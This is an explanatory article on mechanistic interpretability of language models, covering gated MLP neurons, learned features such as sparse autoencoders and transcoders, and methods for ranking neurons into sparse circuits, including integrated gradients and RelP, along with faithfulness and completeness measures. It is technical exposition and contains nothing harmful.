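# Sparse circuits in the neuron basis of language models and what they mean for mechanistic interpretability

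## Neurons, learned features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Much of it concerns language models, which take text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Training sets the billions of numerical weights in such a model automatically, so the finished model comes with no explanation of what its parts do. In an informal 2022 note, Chris Olah compared interpreting a network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. In this comparison, the weights correspond to the program's binary, and the numbers the network computes on a given input correspond to its memory. A neuron, or some other direction in the space of those numbers, corresponds to a variable.

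Explaining a language model depends on choosing the right unit, just as understanding even a simple program depends on knowing where one variable ends and the next begins. The two main candidates are neurons, which are part of the model itself, and learned features, which are part of a second network that researchers train on the model's internal activity. From 2023 onwards, most work on the inner workings of language models used learned features because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) then reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give equally compact explanations if measured in the right place.

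### The transformer layer and its neurons

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, so that the vector for a verb can take in whether an earlier subject was plural. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector and leave what was there in place. After layer *i* the vector at a position is therefore

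`r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)`

where `a(i)` is the attention output and `m(i)` the MLP output. This running sum is the residual stream. Every block takes its input from it, after a normalisation that rescales the vector, and the model computes its logits from the final sum. Since everything enters by addition, one can take any block, or any piece of a block, and work out the exact vector that it contributed.

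The MLP of the original transformer multiplied its input by a matrix, set all negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU), then multiplied the result by a second matrix. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested versions with a third matrix that acts as a gate. With the same number of parameters, the variant named SwiGLU lowered log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 1.677 to 1.636 on unseen text. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain. Later models that use the design include Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 (*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, 2026).

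Let `x` be the normalised residual stream vector at one position. The gated MLP computes

`h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)`

`out = W_down h`

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU is the smooth function z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is very negative. `W_gate` and `W_up` map the input into a wider space, and `W_down` maps the result back to the width of the residual stream.

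An MLP neuron is one entry of `h`. Its activation is the value of that entry, after the nonlinearity and before the down projection. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 12,288 neurons in each of its 36 layers, which makes 442,368 in total, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues them. For a single neuron *i* the formula becomes

`h_i = SiLU(g_i · x) × (u_i · x)`

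where `g_i` and `u_i` are the neuron's rows in the gate and up matrices. Multiplying out the down projection gives

`out = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + h_3 w_3 + …`

where `w_i` is the neuron's column in `W_down`. Each neuron thus adds its activation times one vector, and that vector is the same for every text the model will ever process. The text determines only the multiple.

That multiple can be negative. A neuron in the older ReLU design could never go below zero, so it either added its vector or did nothing. Some worked values for a gated neuron:

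| Gate value g · x | Up value u · x | SiLU(g · x) | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 | adds a large multiple of w |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 | subtracts a large multiple of w |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | subtracts a small multiple of w |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | adds a small multiple of w |
| −8 | 2 | −0.003 | −0.005 | almost none |

A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative only if its gate is open, meaning that the gate value is clearly positive. The activation then has the same sign as the up value. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, illustrate this with an idealised neuron whose gate vector detects that a verb is likely to come next and whose up vector detects the word "review". When a verb is unlikely, the activation is close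 to zero. When a verb is likely, the activation is positive if the residual stream points towards "review" and negative if it points away. The small values in the table's third and fourth rows come from SiLU's shallow dip below zero. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons in which this dip matters, so treating SiLU as a smoothed ReLU misses part of how those neurons behave.

Flipping the signs of both `u_i` and `w_i` doesn't change what the neuron does, so which of its two signs counts as "positive" is an accident of training. Many researchers therefore describe each sign separately and call it a neuron pole. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 promotes the token "John" when the text concerns either the password cracker John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. This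 neuron's gate opens only for negative activations, so the neuron adds −w, and an analyst who looked up the tokens that w promotes would be reading the wrong pole.

### Why neuron coordinates differ from output coordinates

Only the entries of the activations `h` should be called neurons, although the MLP output is also a list of numbers. A rotation in two dimensions shows why.

The nonlinearity in an MLP acts on each coordinate separately, so replacing the neurons with other directions as coordinates generally changes what the network computes. For example, if a hidden layer with two neurons and a plain ReLU has the values (1, −1) before the nonlinearity, ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the values are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. SiLU and the entrywise product in a gated MLP have the same effect. Reordering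 the neurons, flipping signs in the way described above, or doubling `u_i` while halving `w_i` preserves the computation, but none of these changes mixes one neuron with another.

The MLP output behaves differently, because rotating it doesn't change what a later unit computes if that unit's weights are rotated too. Suppose the output is (1, 1) and a later unit has weights (1, 0), so that it takes in only the first coordinate and gets 1. Rotating the output by 45 degrees gives (0, √2), and rotating the weights gives (1/√2, 1/√2), so the result is still 1. Applying the same rotation to everything that adds to the residual stream and everything that takes input from it would leave the model's predictions unchanged for every text. Normalisation doesn't prevent this, because it divides by the vector's length, which a rotation preserves, and the matrices that follow can absorb its learned scaling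 factors.

But in this example the output had two nonzero coordinates before the rotation and one afterwards. The number of MLP output coordinates that "matter" therefore depends partly on a choice of axes that the architecture does not determine. This is a problem for some of the older evidence against neurons because, as Arora and colleagues note, prior work on circuits used the MLP output as its baseline when comparing neurons with learned features.

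A privileged basis is a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out. Arora and colleagues take the term from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The neuron basis, which describes MLP activity by each neuron's activation, is privileged. The residual stream has no privileged basis by design, but in trained models its coordinates are not quite interchangeable. Caples and Neuhaus describe how widely they vary in scale. Anthropic researchers had earlier suspected that differences between the coordinates come from Adam, the standard training algorithm, which normalises its updates coordinate by coordinate.

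A privileged basis makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons, but does not guarantee it. For some years, the evidence suggested that this alignment mostly had not happened.

### From neurons to learned features

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how neurons for simple shapes in InceptionV1, an image classification network, combine into neurons for recognisable objects. Some neurons did not correspond to a single shape or object. The best known of these responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When one neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, this is called polysemanticity. It also occurs in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

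The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features, or properties of the input, than it has dimensions. A space with a thousand dimensions can contain only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but it can contain an enormous number that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are present in any one text, the small overlaps between their directions cause little interference. A network could then represent each feature with its own combination of neurons, and each neuron would help represent many features.

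Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons and superposition is one possible cause of it, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Neurons can be polysemantic even when a layer has as many dimensions as features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one along each diagonal. Both neurons respond to both features, yet a 45-degree rotation would separate the features perfectly. Whether superposition occurs in MLP neurons is still disputed. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it only in the residual stream.

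Anthropic's researchers first tried to solve the problem by changing the model. One attempt replaced the activation function with the softmax linear unit. According to a summary titled *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, this raised the share of MLP neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%, though it may also have hidden other features more deeply. Bricken and colleagues later went further and trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, even though this constraint rules out superposition.

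Bricken and colleagues explain the result with a small example. A model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and it faces four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69, so training to predict text favors the neuron that mixes two meanings. They concluded that no change of architecture would produce a language model whose neurons all have a single meaning. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a toy example and experiments with extreme sparsity, but it led them to leave the model as it was and look for better units in its activations after training.

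Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a network that rebuilds an activation vector from a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. Given an activation vector `x` (here any activations one wants to decompose), it computes

`f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)`

`x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + …`

Each `f_i` is the activation of feature *i*, each `d_i` is that feature's direction, and `b` and `b_enc` are constant offsets learned in training. The training objective is the sum of the squared reconstruction error and a penalty that grows with the size of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They judged the features far easier to interpret than the neurons. Other researchers have since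 trained SAEs on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream of much larger models.

An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input vector, so it does not explain how the MLP produced that vector. A transcoder approximates the MLP's computation by learning to predict the block's output from its input, also through a large set of features of which few are active. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace influence from feature to feature without passing through the MLP's nonlinearity.

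Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A CLT feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and all later ones. In symbols, the prediction for layer ℓ is a sum over every layer ℓ′ up to and including ℓ:

`y(ℓ) ≈ Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′)`

where `a(ℓ′)` holds the activations of the features that take their input at layer ℓ′. If a model keeps amplifying the same piece of information over five layers, a set of ordinary transcoders needs a feature in each of the five, whereas a CLT can cover them all with one. Explanations become shorter, and the second network becomes very large. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 30 million features.

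Nick Cammarata disputes the reasoning behind the move away from neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026. He recalls that researchers came to see networks as knots they had to untangle before they could study them, and argues that he and others had misread the evidence from InceptionV1. Shone and Dunlap trace the move to polysemanticity and two other observations, that representations seemed to change from layer to layer and that single facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

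### Circuits, and what "sparse" means

Explaining a behaviour requires identifying the units involved and how they affect one another. A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's computation that accounts for its behaviour on some task. Its nodes are units such as neurons or learned features, and its edges represent how strongly one node influences another. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, since it may play a different role at each. They also let the circuit vary with the input. One of their tasks is subject-verb agreement, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". A circuit for this task would contain nodes that detect the plural subject, nodes that carry that information forward, and nodes that raise the logit of "are".

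Researchers can draw circuits at any scale. Some early work on language models used whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, which keeps the graph small but reveals little about what happens inside a block that serves many purposes. Finer units reveal more, as long as the graph remains manageable. This is why the literature emphasizes "sparse" circuits, but the word covers at least three claims. These are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

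A circuit is sparse when few units account for a behaviour. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred MLP neurons suffice to control subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. To test a circuit, they replace every unit outside it with its average over a set of example sentences and measure the share of the behaviour that survives, called faithfulness. The averages still contain the information that the examples share, such as that a verb should come next. The hundred neurons therefore only have to supply what differs between the sentences, which is singular or plural, and the model needs other units as well to write the sentence.

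Activation sparsity is the claim that, on each token of ordinary text, one can switch off most neurons and leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they examined in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) compared 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts are compatible with a circuit of a hundred neurons for a single behaviour, such as subject-verb agreement, because predicting the next token of arbitrary text draws on a great many behaviours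 at once.

Weight sparsity means that most of a model's trained parameters are exactly zero. Ordinary language models do not have this property. Any neuron in them can affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream, and a small circuit in such a model is small because few of those connections have much effect when the model runs on the inputs tested. Gao and colleagues (2025) instead trained transformers with sparse weights, so that most connections are absent.

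Sparsity alone does not make a circuit readable. Bricken and colleagues trained models with only one active neuron at a time, the greatest activation sparsity possible, and the neurons still mixed meanings. Even when the meaning of each unit is clear, a circuit can be too large to understand. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Circuits built from learned features have the same problem. After heavy pruning, the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues produce often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which they call too much to interpret all at once. A fair comparison between neurons and learned features should measure circuit size and separately test whether short descriptions of the units are accurate.

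The comparison matters in practice because neurons need no additional training or labels, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) stress in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, while an SAE or a transcoder is a second model that someone has to train, store and check. Its reconstruction is also inexact, so part of the original computation ends up in an error term that no feature explains. A developer who wants to follow a model through its own training has to repeat this work as the weights change. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT can take significant cost and effort to train, and that their method could use MLP neurons instead and still give useful insights, but they judged the gain in clarity worthwhile. Work from 2026 has reopened the question of whether that gain holds up against neurons measured before the down projection and ranked by a good estimate of their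 effect on the output.

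## Ranking neurons by their effect on an output

To find the hundred or so neurons that control subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues first needed to express the behaviour as a number. They used the logit difference, the logit of the right next word minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

`m = logit(right word) − logit(wrong word)`

After "The parents", the right word is "are" and the wrong word is "is". If their logits are 14 and 11, their difference m is 3. A difference in logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, so the model assigns "are" about twenty times the probability of "is". A neuron that raises both logits equally has no effect on m, so it doesn't count in the ranking.

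The most direct way to measure a neuron's effect on m is activation patching. Researchers take a counterfactual sentence that differs only in the relevant respect, here "The parent". They run the model on the original sentence, replace one neuron's activation with its value from the counterfactual, and record how much m changes. Each neuron needs its own run at each token. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that the compute required therefore grows in proportion to the number of components, which can make a full sweep of a large model impractical. For Qwen3-8B, which has 442,368 neurons, a six-token sentence would take about 2.7 million runs. Three hundred such sentences would take about 800 million, or three months at a hundred runs per second.

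Gradients provide a shortcut. The gradient of m with respect to an activation is the rate at which m changes when that activation changes slightly. One backward pass, the procedure that also computes weight updates during training, gives this rate for every neuron at once. Attribution patching multiplies the rate by the difference between the neuron's two activations:

`effect of v ≈ (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v`

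where `x` is the original sentence and `x′` the counterfactual. This takes two runs of the model and one backward pass, however many neurons there are. But it assumes that m changes along a straight line as the activation moves from one value to the other, and Kramár and colleagues found two kinds of failure in which the method overlooks components that matter.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem using the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so the shortcut gives x no credit, even though setting x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0.

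Their solution, integrated gradients (IG), averages the gradient over the whole path between a baseline and the actual input. For a network F with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the score of input *i* is

`IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα`

with α running from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the actual input). In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and x gets a score of 1, which is exactly how much the output changed. This holds in general: the scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). The property is called conservation here; many papers call it completeness, a word that circuit research also uses for something else.

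Computers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at n evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was so nonlinear. Arora and colleagues used 10 points.

The original method scores a network's inputs, but neurons are inside the network. Researchers have adapted the method to score neurons in three ways, which differ either in what moves along the path or in how they combine the gradients with the neuron's changes in activation.

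Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, keeps the path at the input and counts the part of the effect that flows through a given neuron. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, derived an equivalent formula that requires much less computation. It multiplies the neuron's gradient at each step by the change in its activation over that step, then sums the products. Conductance satisfies conservation for any layer that every route from input to output must cross. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past each MLP, so the neurons of one MLP account for only part of the total effect.

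*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced IG-inputs. It uses the same path as conductance, but averages the gradient along the path and then multiplies by the neuron's total change in activation. The two methods disagree when the activation changes unevenly. Suppose it goes from 0 to 1 during the first of two steps and stays there, while the gradient is 2 at the first step and 0 at the second. Conductance gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. IG-inputs gives 1 × 1 = 1, because its average includes the gradient from the second step, when the activation did not change. Arora and colleagues consider conductance the most principled of the three versions and regret that recent benchmarks do not use it.

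For their own main experiments they used IG-activations, from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Here the sentence stays fixed, and the neuron's own activation moves from its counterfactual value to its original one:

`score = (v(x) − v(x′)) × average of ∂m/∂v along the way`

If only one neuron's activation changed, the exact integral would equal the effect that activation patching measures, so there would be no reason to prefer it to patching. Scoring every neuron with a few backward passes requires changing many activations together, and each neuron's gradient then also depends on the other neurons' activations.

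Integrated gradients can be noisy. Ten points may be too few to follow a curve that bends sharply, and each gradient has passed through dozens of layers of normalisation, attention and nonlinearities. The points along the path are also artificial, since nothing in ordinary text corresponds to a vector halfway between "parent" and "parents". Using more points takes more compute. Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that integrated gradients needed about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion or more parameters.

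A more principled score can also be a worse predictor. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that, in an image classifier, conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the effect of ablating single filters (groups of neurons that share weights), while plain gradient times activation reached 0.92. They argue that ablating filters one at a time artificially favours the plain gradient. When they trained small classifiers on the five filters that each method ranked highest, the filters chosen by conductance gave an accuracy of 69%, against 57% for those chosen by gradient times activation.

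### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, return to a single backward pass and change how it treats nonlinear operations. Their method, relevance patching, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique that traces an output back through a network with a separate rule for each kind of operation. Arora and colleagues developed the same idea concurrently, and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. Their version works as follows:

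1. Run the model on the sentence and store all intermediate values.
2. Treat three sets of these values as constants: the number that each normalisation divides by, the attention pattern (how much each position takes from every other position), and the factor σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) in SiLU(z) = z × σ(z).
3. Halve the gradient at the product of gate and up values in each MLP. This is the half rule.
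4. Take one backward pass from the logit difference.
5. Multiply each neuron's modified gradient by its activation, or by its change in activation, and average over the sentences.

The constants are the values the model has just computed, so the forward pass produces the same activations and logits as before, and only the backward pass changes. The neurons with the highest scores then form the circuit.

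RelP's treatment of SiLU shows why it can work better than an ordinary gradient. At z = 2, the gradient is 1.09, the slope of the tangent. RelP instead uses σ(2) = 0.88, the slope of a straight line from the origin to the curve at that point. This is also the average of SiLU's gradient between 0 and 2, so for this one function RelP gives the exact result of integrated gradients from a zero baseline, without computing the gradient at a series of points. The two methods still differ for the network as a whole.

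The half rule is easiest to see in a single gated neuron with a gate value of 2 and an up value of 3. Its activation is SiLU(2) × 3, or about 5.28. The rule determines how much of this to attribute to each value.

| Method | Credit to gate value | Credit to up value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient × input | 6.54 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
| RelP without the half rule | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 |
| RelP with the half rule | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
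| Integrated gradients from zero, 10 steps | 3.27 | 2.61 | 5.88 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, exact | 2.94 | 2.34 | 5.28 |

With σ(2) held constant, the activation is 0.88 × gate × up. The gradient for the gate value is 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, and multiplying it by the gate value of 2 gives 5.28. The same calculation for the up value also gives 5.28. Each score equals the entire product, so their total is twice the activation, and halving both corrects this. With the plain gradient, the total before halving is 11.83, more than double the activation, because the gradient also includes the change in σ.

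Without the half rule, each gated MLP on a path would double the credit that passes through it, so a neuron whose influence runs through five later MLPs would get 32 times too much credit for that path. Early neurons would tend to rank too high because more MLPs follow them. Arora and colleagues prove that RelP with the half rule satisfies conservation, as integrated gradients do, but needs only one backward pass.

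Conservation doesn't determine how to divide the credit, as the last two methods that reach 5.28 in the table show. Freezing all of SiLU(2) and giving the up value all the credit would also preserve the total. Sundararajan and colleagues made a related objection to LRP in 2017, that two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores because they implement it differently. The objection carries less weight when the aim is to explain how one particular network works inside, but it still means that RelP scores depend partly on convention.

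If the attention pattern is frozen, RelP doesn't count a neuron's influence on where later attention heads attend. For example, some neurons may matter because they make a later head attend to the subject of the sentence instead of another noun. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not freeze attention in their experiments, so results labeled RelP don't all come from the same rules.

Arora and colleagues use these approximations only to choose neurons, and measure the resulting circuit's faithfulness on the original model. A poor ranking can therefore make a circuit look larger than necessary, but it cannot make an unfaithful circuit pass the test. If a circuit of a hundred neurons passes, a hundred are enough, however the researchers found them. A method that finds no small circuit may just have ranked the neurons badly, which could also be true of older results that counted against neurons.

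### Paired and unpaired data

Arora and colleagues rank neurons using counterfactual pairs from the subject-verb agreement benchmark, such as "The parents" and "The parent". They use 300 pairs for each type of sentence and test the circuits on 40 other pairs. Each neuron's score is its change in activation between the two sentences multiplied by its gradient, so a neuron with the same activation in both scores zero.

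For most behaviours nobody has a set of matching sentences. In that case Marks and colleagues, and later Arora and colleagues, replace the counterfactual activation with zero, so the score becomes

`score = v(x) × modified gradient`

The unpaired score estimates what would happen if the neuron were off, and it can differ a great deal from the paired score. A neuron that always favours "are" over "is", whatever the subject, gets credit in the unpaired version but not in the paired one. It is then likely to waste a place in the circuit, because the test replaces ablated neurons with their average activation, and a neuron that never varies is already at its average. The unpaired experiments on agreement still use some counterfactual information, since the logit difference needs a wrong verb to compare with. For questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues removed this requirement by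 explaining the sum of the five highest logits instead.

The half rule fits the zero baseline better than the paired one. If the same neuron's gate value falls from 2 to 1 in the counterfactual sentence while its up value stays at 3, its activation drops from 5.28 to 2.19, a change of 3.09. The plain gradient predicts 3.27, which is close, but RelP predicts only 1.32, because the half rule divides the credit as if both factors had gone to zero together. Conservation therefore holds exactly for a zero baseline but not for pairs. If RelP underestimates most paths in the same way, the order of the neurons may still be about right, but this has to be tested by experiment.

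### How the methods compare

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked how closely attribution patching and RelP reproduce activation patching. They used a task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Anna gave a book to" should continue with "Tom". The counterfactual sentence swaps the roles of the two names. Over 100 such pairs, these were the correlations with activation patching for MLP outputs in six of the eight models:

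| Model | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 |

The Qwen2-7B result matters more for the work on neurons than the dramatic improvement in GPT-2 large, because Qwen2-7B has gated MLPs and is the closest of these models in size to Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen2-7B, RelP is better than attribution patching but still only moderately accurate. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, and in GPT-2 small RelP did slightly worse than attribution patching on them. The researchers summed the scores across each output vector, so all these correlations are for whole blocks and don't show whether RelP would rank individual neurons correctly.

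They came closer to that in a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model. RelP produced more faithful neuron circuits with a single backward pass than integrated gradients did with 10 steps.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark allows a broader comparison. Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built it to test whether new methods are real improvements, with four tasks and five models. In its circuit localisation track, a method ranks a model's components or the connections between them. The benchmark then keeps only the top-ranked ones, at a range of circuit sizes, and measures faithfulness at each size. Arora and colleagues report the average distance between faithfulness and 1, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. Their results for Llama 3.1 include Syed, Rager and Conmy's method from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated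 Circuit Discovery*, which applies the plain gradient to connections:

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science questions, easy | Science questions, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
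| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP ties with the plain gradient on this benchmark, although Arora and colleagues describe it as the best-performing method. It has the best score on three tasks but shares it on two of them, and they reported only the best of the RelP variants they tried. RelP does clearly beat IG-activations, the method it replaces in their neuron experiments. The benchmark's units are attention heads and entire MLP blocks, so the main evidence for using RelP on single neurons comes from the agreement tests, where it needed fewer neurons than IG-activations to reach the same faithfulness.

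*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, extends the benchmark to neurons. Its method learns scores instead of computing them from a formula. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the method draws a random circuit size k, softly replaces the components outside the current top k with their counterfactual values, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because k varies, the resulting single ranking should work at every circuit size. The method ranked first on the benchmark's official leaderboard, scoring 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95 (higher is better). On the public test set, it significantly outperformed every baseline tested, for both components and connections. Arora and colleagues also found that the methods' rankings differ most for MLPs, so the choice of method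 probably matters more for neurons than for attention heads.

Learned rankings require thousands of training steps per task, while RelP needs one backward pass per sentence, so RelP is still useful for a quick look at a new behaviour. Gradient methods can also be combined. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition on the same benchmark, entries did particularly well when they merged several rankings or filtered out components with unstable effects.

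Arora, Acharya and colleagues also identify two flaws in the leaderboard's measure, the area under the faithfulness curve. The first is that the logit difference has no upper limit, so faithfulness can rise far above 1 at some circuit sizes and offset failures at others. The version in the table above avoids this by measuring the distance from 1. The second flaw, which affects both versions, is that circuits containing half the model or more make up half of the area, while very small circuits count for almost nothing. The smallest circuit size on the leaderboard's grid is 0.1% of the components. In a model with Qwen3-8B's number of neurons, this would be 442 neurons before counting token positions separately, which is already larger than the circuits that make the case for neurons interesting. Arora, Acharya and colleagues' alternative measure uses a logarithmic scale for size and checks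 how often the right word still scores higher than the wrong one.

### Where a linear approximation fails

Zhang and Wang studied when attribution patching goes wrong in five families of models with up to 9 billion parameters. They found that most of the error comes from how the network downstream of the neuron responds, rather than from the curvature of the neuron's own activation function (the local curvature). The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Using the local curvature to correct the estimates raised the error above 750%.

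Their own correction adds the next term in the approximation. If δ is the change in activation and H describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves, then

`effect ≈ gradient × δ + ½ δ H δ`

The second term takes one more backward pass per component. If it is similar in size to the first, the original estimate may even have the wrong sign. Zhang and Wang therefore suggest scoring every component with the original estimate and correcting only the scores that seem unreliable. A version that splits the change into five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

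These corrections improve the estimate for one component at a time, but a circuit test ablates hundreds of thousands of neurons together, and their individual effects may not add up to their combined effect. Suppose m = min(a + b, 1), where a and b are the activations of two neurons, both equal to 1. Setting either to zero leaves m at 1, so activation patching gives both neurons a score of zero, as does the plain gradient. Yet setting both to zero lowers m to 0. If instead m = a × b, setting either to zero lowers m from 1 to 0, so the individual effects add up to 2, even though setting both to zero lowers m by only 1.

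Arora, Acharya and colleagues note that accounting for all such interactions would require testing every subset of neurons. Twenty neurons have over a million subsets. Correcting only for pairs would still add about half a million terms for a thousand neurons.

Integrated gradients from zero work better on the first example. They give each neuron a score of ½, as does RelP if it freezes the ratio of output to input. But you still can't tell from equal scores that either neuron would be enough without the other. A circuit containing only a would be perfectly faithful, yet ablating it would change nothing, because b would still produce the same output. Arora and colleagues therefore also ablate the circuit itself and check whether the behaviour disappears.

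## How small a neuron circuit can be

To turn a ranking of neurons into a claim about a circuit, researchers choose a cut-off, keep the neurons above it and test what the model can still do without the rest. The circuit's size depends on how they count units and what they replace the omitted ones with.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The standard replacement is mean ablation, which sets a unit's activation to its average over a set of example sentences. When the sentences share a template, each position gets its own average, so a neuron's activation at the subject becomes its average activation at the subject. Let m now be the logit difference averaged over the test sentences. The test needs four values of it:

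- `m(model)`, from the intact model
- `m(circuit)`, with every unit outside the circuit ablated
- `m(rest)`, with only the circuit ablated
- `m(none)`, with every unit ablated

Faithfulness and completeness are then

`faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))`

`completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))`

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing, because a lower score means the circuit leaves less out.

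Suppose the intact model has an average logit difference of 4.0, which falls to 0.5 when every unit is ablated by setting it to its average activation. The circuit alone gives 3.6, and ablating only the circuit leaves 0.7. Faithfulness is (3.6 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.89, and completeness is (0.7 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.06. Without subtracting 0.5 from the numerator and denominator, an empty circuit would have a faithfulness of 0.5 / 4.0, or about 0.13.

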